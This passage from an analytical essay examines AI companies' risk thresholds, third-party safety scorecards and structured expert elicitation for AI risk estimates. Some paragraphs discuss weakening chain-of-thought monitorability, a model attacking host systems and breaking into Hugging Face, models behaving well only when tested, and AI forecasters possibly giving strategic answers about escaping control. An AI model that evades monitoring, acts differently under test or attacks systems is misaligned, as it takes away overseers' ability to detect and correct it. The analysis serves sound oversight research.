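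The companies have a reasonable excuse for not publishing probabilities. Google DeepMind writes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. A published figure of 0.3% could look far more precise than the evidence justifies. A range would avoid most of that problem. A regulator would learn more from "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50" than from "acceptable", and would also see how little the company knows.

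### Capability in place of risk

What a model can do is only one part of the risk it poses. For misuse, a simple model of the risk would be:

expected harm = harmful requests × share that get past the safeguards × chance that the help leads to an attack × damage per attack

A capability threshold mostly concerns the last two factors. Astra's published test results give some idea of how much the second one matters. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If those rates held for 1,000 real requests of the same kind, Astra would help with 85 and Sol with 410.

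Which model is riskier then depends on how much more useful Astra's help is. Suppose Sol's help leads to a serious attack once in 1,000 times, which gives 0.41 expected attacks. If Astra's help leads to one once in 100 times, it gives 0.85 expected attacks, about twice as many. If the rate is once in 250 times, it gives 0.34, and Astra, the Critical model, is safer than Sol, the High one. OpenAI's announcement includes many test results but no such estimate, which it would need to show how the overall risk has changed. The figures here leave out the classifiers and account checks that OpenAI adds to the model's own refusals, and attackers who keep trying until something works.

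The levels shouldn't be used to rank released models by how dangerous they are. A Critical model that only a few vetted testers can use may pose less risk than a High model open to a billion people. A Critical rating can still work as a trigger, because its purpose is to make the company restrict access, but it misleads journalists, investors or customers who take it as a measure of the risk that remains afterwards.

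Anthropic's table partly avoids the problem by including how people use a model. Its threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to work autonomously and covertly. The same model could therefore cross the threshold at one company but not at another that gives it less access.

The safeguards a company requires can also depend on its competitors. When deciding if a risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider whether similarly capable public models have weaker protections, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it has to announce the change, show that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than that developer. This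 reasoning is fair for each release, but if five companies all use it, each may correctly conclude that its own model adds little risk while the total stays high.

### Close to the line

With any threshold, a small difference in a model's ability can decide whether a company has to secure its training systems, delay a release and pay for monitoring. Test scores are too noisy to measure such small differences well.

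Suppose a company sets a pass mark of 80% on a test with 20 tasks, the same number as in OpenAI's V8 test. A model that can solve 75% of such tasks in the long run should fail, but with one attempt at each task it would pass 41% of the time. A model that can solve 85% would fail 17% of the time. The second error is usually worse, because the company might then skip necessary safeguards.

OpenAI deals with this by treating the pass mark as one piece of evidence and assuming that any one round of testing may understate what a model can do. It also tests versions of a model that almost never refuse, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds that are meant to trip early, so a model that falls just short of one should still be some distance from the critical level.

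The margin between an alert threshold and the critical level helps only if it stays in place. Google DeepMind may update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company considers the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. This is reasonable if the original test turned out to be too easy, but a company in a hurry would also want to do it. Outsiders can tell the two cases apart only if the company publishes the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

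### Levels that affect one another

The frameworks mostly rate each area separately, so they can hide a risk spread over several areas, as can a matrix that rates risks one at a time. For example, a company might want safeguards whenever a model adds at least a 1% yearly chance of severe harm in any one area. Model A adds 1.1% in cybersecurity and nothing elsewhere, so it crosses a threshold. Model B adds 0.8% in each of four areas and crosses none, although its total is about 3.2%, nearly three times Model A's.

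Abilities can also make one another more dangerous. In its description of High cybersecurity risk, OpenAI recognises that a model with strong hacking skills that can also work for a long time without direction might get around the company's monitoring, and so undermine its control over every other risk. OpenAI's rules partly reflect this. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked area and also shows an ability to undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards has to hold up against that ability. Google DeepMind likewise says the ability to speed up AI research could increase several other risks.

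Astra may be an example of such an interaction. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model's system card also reports a substantial decline in how well its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, can be monitored. OpenAI relies partly on this monitoring to catch Astra taking unauthorised actions, yet its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers monitorability and the Preparedness ratings in separate chapters.

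Suppose a model attempts a dangerous unauthorised action in 100 of every million tasks. A monitor that catches 95% of these lets 5 through. If the model's reasoning becomes harder to read and the monitor catches only 80%, 20 get through. This quadruples the risk without changing the model's cybersecurity rating.

The real effect could be much smaller. OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions and internal activity, and Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them. Monitoring matters less if a model rarely misbehaves. But a model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, and its written reasoning is one of the main places researchers would look for signs of this. If that reasoning becomes harder to monitor, it is therefore harder to tell whether good test results reflect how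 the model behaves elsewhere, as well as to catch misbehaviour.

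## How reliable are the scorecards that grade those frameworks?

Outside groups grade companies' safety frameworks so that regulators, investors and journalists don't have to read them all. Like risk matrices, their scorecards are scoring grids, but they rate companies instead of risks. The results depend on similar choices about scales, weights and raters.

The most detailed one comes from the non-profit SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, 780 scores in all, and published the results in December 2025. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. These are the scores from the revised 2026 edition:

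| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
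| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median total score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, which is what a company would score if it matched the best framework on every criterion. Most companies could therefore score much higher by copying promises that others already make. Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) have the best scores on 16 criteria, though they may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

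None of the twelve companies defines its maximum acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity. Nine score zero on looking for unidentified risks, and the median score for measures against loss of control is 6%.

### What the percentages mean

Each criterion gets a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that covers it adequately but leaves important gaps gets 50%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. The scale is ordinal, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean the company has done a third of what safety requires. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that distinctions in the middle of the scale are coarse.

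The choice of labels matters less here than the weights. If the seven grades were evenly spaced, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would grow only from 1.1 percentage points to 1.7. The weights are nested, so each criterion counts for a share of its group, which counts for a share of a larger group, and so on up to the total. For a few criteria, however, strong third-party checks can replace a company's own evidence if they score higher.

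One small branch of the governance dimension, called oversight, is enough to change who comes first:

| Criterion | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee oversees decisions about risk | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| Another body outside the board oversees them | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Oversight score | | 50% | 45% |

Each criterion makes up half of the oversight score, which is 20% of governance, and governance is 25% of the total, so each criterion counts for 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5% of the total. OpenAI gets its 90% for a board safety committee, and its framework lets the board reverse management's decisions. Anthropic gets its 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company consults on policy changes and keeps informed about its models.

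Someone could reasonably think the power to reverse a decision matters more than being consulted, and weight the two criteria 75% and 25%. Anthropic's oversight score would then be 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 37.5%, and OpenAI's 0.75 × 90 = 67.5%. Recalculated from the individual scores, Anthropic's total would fall from 34.5% to 33.8%, while OpenAI's would rise from 33.4% to 34.5%, putting OpenAI in first place.

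Much of the ranking is more robust than that. OpenAI scores higher than nine of the other companies on all four dimensions, so no reweighting could put any of the nine ahead of it. G42 scores higher than OpenAI only on governance, by 38% to 35%. The scorecard is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger published frameworks than most companies, though it provides almost no evidence about which of the two was better.

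### Who gave the scores

One researcher scored the first three dimensions for every company and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed the scores and reasons, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. Stelling and colleagues report few substantial disagreements, but the reviewers started from existing scores. This procedure catches mistakes but doesn't produce the two independent sets of ratings needed to calculate kappa.

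Using one scorer per dimension makes companies easier to compare, because a harsh scorer is harsh on all of them, but it makes the dimensions harder to compare. The peer ceiling is 75% for governance and between 39% and 54% for the other dimensions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This is plausible, but a more generous scorer for governance could also explain part of the gap.

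Comparing the study's two editions gives a rough idea of how stable the scores are. No company's total changed by more than a point, and the order stayed the same. Scores on single dimensions changed more. On risk analysis, Meta led OpenAI by 30% to 25% in the first edition, but OpenAI leads by 28% to 27% in the revised one. The paper mentions no change to either company's framework between editions, so rescoring probably caused the swap.

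### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on more than their frameworks. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, which also include current harms, whistleblowing and plans for existential safety. Seven experts, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, read the same evidence and gave letter grades for the domains they knew about. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

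Several independent reviewers are better than one, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell from the averages how closely the reviewers agreed. It could publish the spread of grades without naming anyone.

The letter grades also lose information. The Index converts them to numbers (a C is 2.0, a C+ is 2.3 and a B− is 2.7) and rounds the averages down to get the overall grade. Anthropic's 2.66 therefore becomes a C+, and OpenAI's 2.28 a C. Rounding to the nearest grade would give them a B− and a C+. Only one company would then fail, rather than three, because xAI's 0.65 and DeepSeek's 0.47 are both closer to a D− (0.7) than to an F (0). Yet the three failing grades were among the Index's key findings, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeated them.

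Changes over time are hard to interpret for other reasons. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. Over the same period, the Future of Life Institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and xAI did not return the institute's survey, which it had always done before. Worse conduct may explain some of the fall, but the published grades don't separate its effect from that of the changes in measurement.

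### An earlier rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which predates both of these editions, proposes seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help raters apply them. Two criteria cover whether a framework would work: whether following it would keep risks acceptable, and whether it allows for uncertainty. Three cover whether the company will follow it, and two cover whether outsiders can tell. Raters grade the framework from A to F on each criterion. The paper gives sample grades for five unnamed frameworks to show the format, but doesn't rate any real company.

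The rubric has a clear advantage over SaferAI's scorecard because it directly grades how likely the company is to comply. Its sample table also gives each framework seven grades and no total, which is sensible because some of the criteria conflict. A promise to stop training at the first sign of danger might score well on keeping risks acceptable but badly on feasibility, and an average would hide that difference.

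Alaga and colleagues expected their rubric to produce inconsistent scores, since many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and thought raters might struggle to tell the six grades apart. The grade definitions make this harder by combining three tests: how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort matches the stakes. A rater could easily give the same framework a B on one test and a D on another. Alaga and colleagues suggested applying the rubric through surveys, Delphi studies, or audits with access to confidential information, though only an audit would let graders see what a company actually does.

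### Do the scorecards agree?

Both current scorecards grade five of the same companies:

| Company | SaferAI total | Index, overall score | Index, frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | C− |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D |

SaferAI's scorecard and the Index rank nine of the ten possible pairs of companies in the same order. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at least this closely only about 4% of the time. The scorecards disagree on the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, possibly because the two companies are less than a point apart on SaferAI's scorecard. Timing could also explain the disagreement. SaferAI scored the frameworks available in October 2025, while the Index used evidence up to June 2026, by which time Google DeepMind had updated its framework.

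The agreement between the scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share material. For its frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers assigned the grades. If SaferAI missed an important question or misread a document, both scorecards could contain the same mistake.

Anthropic and OpenAI also score at or near the top in the Index's other five domains, which cover different subjects. Perhaps careful companies tend to be careful about everything. Reviewers who know the companies' reputations might also grade them generously in every domain, and the published averages can't rule that out. Disagreement between the Index and SaferAI's scorecard would be just as hard to interpret, because a company with a vague framework and excellent testing should do badly on SaferAI's scorecard and better on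 the Index, and both grades would be right.

### Do good grades predict good behaviour?

Nobody appears to have tested systematically whether companies with higher grades go on to behave more safely. Stelling and colleagues say that they score commitments, and that companies may do more or less in private. They also say that rating companies' frameworks could encourage "safetywashing", in which a company looks safer than it is. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Their scorecard still gives xAI 75% for reporting its risks to the public, because that score is based on the commitments in the framework.

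Companies can also change their promises after they are graded. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50%, the joint highest score, for a pause commitment that the company later dropped. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges, so all four of its top-ranked companies had retreated. This doesn't show that high grades predict broken promises, since a company that never made a pledge can't withdraw one. Dropping a pledge also has little effect on the total score. The pause criterion makes up 3.25% of SaferAI's score, so a fall from 50% to zero would lower Anthropic's total by only 1.6 points.

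Direct tests of models are a better check on the scorecards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those of xAI's and Google's were cheap to break. This matches the scorecards' rankings, but if two of the four companies' safeguards had held at random, there would still have been a one-in-six chance that they belonged to the two top-ranked companies. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, which could provide another comparison.

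One way to test the scorecards would be to list each framework's checkable promises, such as testing models every six months or publishing results at release, and count how many the company kept a year later. With only twelve companies, the correlation between scores and kept promises would have to be around 0.6 before anyone could confidently distinguish it from chance. Counting incidents instead would be less fair, because companies that monitor and disclose more will also seem to have more of them. This makes it hard to judge the scorecards by cases like OpenAI, which comes second on both although one of its models broke into Hugging Face.

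### Reasons beside the scores

Until someone runs such a test, a scorecard may be most useful for the reasons it gives. Stelling and colleagues publish quotations and explanations with their scores, so a reader can dispute an individual score. For example, they give Anthropic 50% for having third parties check its models of how harm could happen, explaining that Anthropic mentions such a check for security but not for its main risk areas. A stricter reader might give 10%, which would lower Anthropic's total by 0.8 points.

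Quotations also let readers see when a promise has weakened. In February 2025, xAI committed in its framework to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but later dropped the number. A total score would fall slightly at most, and readers couldn't tell from it what had changed.

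Publishing all the scores and weights also lets readers find arithmetic mistakes. Naver scores 10%, 0% and 0% on the three criteria for indicators of risk but gets 15% for the group, although no weighted average of those numbers can exceed 10%. Several other companies' scores for the same group are also too high. In the group on measures against loss of control, the printed weights are 40%, 40% and 20%, but the results fit 30%, 40% and 20%, which add up to only 90%. Correcting both errors would change each total by at most about half a point and leave the ranking unchanged.

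Publishing the criteria lets a company write its framework to suit them. Meta received 10% on one criterion about quantifying acceptable risk for saying it hoped its approach would encourage research on the subject. But the scorecard prints the quotation with the score, so a reader can see how little Meta promised.

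## Does structured expert elicitation give better judgements?

Most ways of improving on a risk matrix need numbers, such as the yearly chance of a pathogen attack or how often debate fails when a model is deceptive. For most AI risks there is no record to take these numbers from, so they have to come from experts. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' numerical judgements. It is meant to prevent what can happen in an ordinary meeting, where the most senior person speaks first and everyone else adjusts their estimates to match.

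### Delphi and IDEA

The research organisation RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the steps:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same briefing.
2. Each expert privately gives an estimate, with written reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments, including those of the outliers.
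4. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle.

A three-round study typically takes three to four months. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank, but experts can still drift towards the group's average without learning anything. In a human panel that Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed, the experts moved towards the average but didn't cite it in writing as a reason.

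IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts study the question and answer alone, discuss their answers together with a facilitator's help, and then answer again privately. A coordinator combines the second answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning, so the experts don't have to agree.

In IDEA, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, and a best guess for each quantity, along with their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Researchers use this format to reduce overconfidence, but the ranges can't be compared directly when experts state different confidence levels. Suppose one expert gives a best guess of 2% and a range of 1% to 4%, with 60% confidence. A coordinator who wants 90% ranges can multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit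 by 90/60 = 1.5, which gives 0.5% to 5%. For rare events this rule can push the lower limit below zero, so fitting a probability distribution to the answers is safer.

### Cooke's classical model

The statistician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, and the true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

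The calibration score shows how well the expert's answers fit that pattern. It starts from the gap between the observed shares (s) and the expected shares (p):

gap = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Suppose expert A answers ten questions, and the truth falls in A's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The gap is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444. Multiplying it by 20, twice the number of questions, gives 0.89. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance. Under the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, this probability is about 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions.

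For expert C, the truth falls in the four intervals 4, 1, 1 and 4 times, which gives a gap of 1.36, a result of 27.3 and a score of about 0.000005. Expert C's ranges missed the truth eight times in ten, when they should have missed it only once in ten.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one that covers everybody's answers:

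information = sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p / share of the flat distribution in that interval)

If the flat distribution runs from 0 to 100, the values 10, 40 and 80 score 0.13, while 20, 30 and 40 score 1.16. The analyst averages this score over the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that these combined scores determine the weights. The next table adds expert B, who is moderately overconfident.

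| Expert | Truths in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.109 | 48% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.117 | 52% |
| C | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 1.16 | 0.000006 | 0.003% |

Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it, which would exclude expert C. Expert B gets slightly more weight than expert A because narrow ranges can make up for mediocre calibration, though not for very poor calibration.

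The coordinator should average the experts' whole distributions, not the ends of their ranges. If one expert's range is 1% to 3% and another's is 30% to 40%, averaging the ends gives 15.5% to 21.5%, which neither expert finds plausible. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in 18 of 33 studies, averaging the ends gave a calibration score low enough to reject the hypothesis of good calibration at the usual 5% level.

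### Do performance weights help?

Those 33 studies took place between 2006 and March 2015 and covered subjects from volcanoes to invasive fish. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test them.

Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the same questions were used to set the weights and to score the forecasts. That test favours performance weights, so they also cross-validated by setting the weights on 80% of the questions and scoring the forecasts on the rest. Performance weights then won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage in the combined score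 fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

This advantage came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, but their calibration score was about 75% as high. An engineer who needs a usable range might accept the lower calibration, but a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model probably cares more about whether the range contains the true value, so equal weights may suit it better.

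Researchers have disputed the evidence for performance weights since 2008, when Robert Clemen tested them by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke objects that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times as much weight as the second, and the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores this forecast on the missing tail. Leaving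 out a head lowers the forecast for heads to 32% in the same way, so the procedure always moves the forecast away from the result it is scored on.

Eggstaff and colleagues used every possible split of the questions so that their results wouldn't depend on single questions, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of 62 studies. The truth was also closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted one in 74% of their predictions. This suggests that performance weights improve best guesses as well as narrowing ranges.

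Cooke invented the method, so the favourable analysis doesn't come from a neutral party, though the data are public. Performance weights seem to help on average, but not for every panel. In one of the 33 studies, they scored less than half as well as equal weights. Colson and Cooke found that neither the number of experts nor the number of questions predicted when the weights would help. The best predictor was whether the panel included at least one very well-calibrated expert.

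### Turning benchmark results into probabilities

SaferAI, the non-profit behind the scorecard of safety frameworks, has used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an initial two-hour pilot on one step of an attack, making and installing malware. The researchers showed experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest task the criminals' AI could solve. They knew professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

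Of 20 people invited, seven answered for every task, and the team later dropped the answers of two people who had misread the question. The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The published individual answers also show what discussion did. The experts worked in two separate groups, and these were their estimates for the fourth task:

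| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, while real malware involves many messy, connected problems. Anyone who had heard only group B would have reported near-perfect agreement on 33%. Five people are too few to show how often discussion drives groups apart like this.

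Experts in the pilot also found gaps in the question. They asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task once or every time. A matrix workshop would probably have missed these gaps, because experts can agree on a word like "possible" while assuming different answers.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ran a longer study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 experts and nine took part. In each of two rounds, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. To save effort, the team didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

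The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, partly because only probabilities are capped at 100%. Expected loss depends on both, so a panel that agrees well on probabilities may still disagree widely about the risk. The experts' estimates also varied more as the AI's assumed ability increased. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify the estimates they dispute.

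### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers the closest real question to the pathogen example. The institute, which runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters, asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. These were the specialists' median estimates of the yearly risk:

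| Scenario | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

These answers are far more useful than a matrix's colours. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and the last two rows show the estimated value of a pair of safeguards. The pathogen matrix would only show the first and last rows as yellow and the other two as red.

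The specialists and superforecasters were wrong about timing. Most thought AI would not match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A company that planned its safeguards around the median date would have been at least five years late.

Another forecast missed in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

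| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no clear benefit from AI, since the small difference in results could easily be due to chance. The trial is only weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but it was a fair test of the forecasts.

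Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work, so raising or lowering all their estimates wouldn't fix both errors. The weak point seems to be inferring real-world harm from test scores, which is also where SaferAI's two groups disagreed.

### Who forecasts best?

The evidence is mixed on whether panels should consist of superforecasters. They were more accurate than the other experts in the trial, but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts from a larger group of 169 people, made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. It makes sense to include both on a panel, because specialists know the mechanisms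 and forecasters have practice at turning arguments into probabilities.

Accuracy on short-term questions may also reveal little about who is right on catastrophic risk. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full group. Individual answers varied far more, with the middle half of the full group ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

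Most people changed their risk estimates little or not at all after learning the trial's result, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, they roughly doubled their estimates, to 0.7%. This is reasonable, since an outbreak also depends on things the trial didn't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

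Repeated surveys should eventually provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters for new predictions. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one wave, which covered AI's effect on AI research and on the leading companies. Many such predictions can be checked within a few years, and panels could then choose members by their record on AI questions specifically.

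### AI forecasters on a panel

AI systems already do better than the public in forecasting contests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that the AI systems' accuracy was close to that of the community's combined prediction but below that of professional forecasters.

A panel therefore has little reason to exclude AI forecasters from questions about the next few months. These forecasters could supply base rates, answer test questions and give a second opinion overnight. Good Judgment, the company known for its superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. The advice is sensible, although the company has a commercial interest in it.

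Estimates of hidden quantities are harder to check than contest forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi studies in which AI models played all the experts, and they first tested these panels on a measurable quantity, how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. Given the other agents' results, panels of leading models were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, while guessing the other agents' average was off by 12 to 20. On SaferAI's malware question, a GPT-5.1 panel differed from group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

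The AI panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Giving the same model different expert personalities changed its first estimates by 2.4 points on average, and discussion cut this difference to 0.5 points. Using a different model changed the estimates by 4.8 points, and a difference of 4.4 points remained after discussion. Giving one model five personalities is therefore a poor substitute for consulting five experts.

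Even using different AI models may add little, because they often make the same mistakes. If forecasters' errors are equally large and each pair of errors has correlation r, averaging n forecasts is as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten forecasts are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones if r is 0.2, but only about 1.2 if r is 0.8. A coordinator should therefore combine the AI forecasts into one or two votes before adding them to the human ones.

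There is also a conflict of interest when AI models estimate the danger of AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, warns that more capable models may recognise when people are assessing risk and give biased or strategic answers. Tests on hacking benchmarks can't rule this out, because a model could answer honestly on those tests but misleadingly about its own chance of escaping control. For such questions, AI estimates should appear separately from the human result, so that readers can see whether the AI estimates changed it.

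### Objections to asking experts for numbers

Cooke's method depends on test questions that resemble the real one, and no recorded event resembles an AI takeover. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that nobody can validate a model of a catastrophe without outcomes, and the model is built to prevent those outcomes. Researchers can test panels only on earlier steps, such as whether novices will succeed in a laboratory or whether a monitor will catch a planted attack. Those tests would identify people whose 90% ranges miss the true answer eight times in ten, but they can't show that a virologist who is well calibrated on the earlier steps is also well calibrated about extinction.

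Panels may also consist of people who think alike. Only nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part in the ransomware study. In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of 24 AI risks, 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey, and 79% of the whole sample came from Europe or North America. Weighting can't remove an error that everybody shares, because a weighted average lies between the lowest and highest estimates. If a panel's estimates range from 1% to 5% and the true probability is 20%, no set of weights will produce the right answer. The only remedy is to recruit people who disagree, which is difficult when few people understand both AI and the field at risk.

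A precise number can also hide how little anyone knows, or what the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. The catastrophic level included financial losses above $100 billion as well as mass death, so some experts may have been thinking of an expensive cyberattack.

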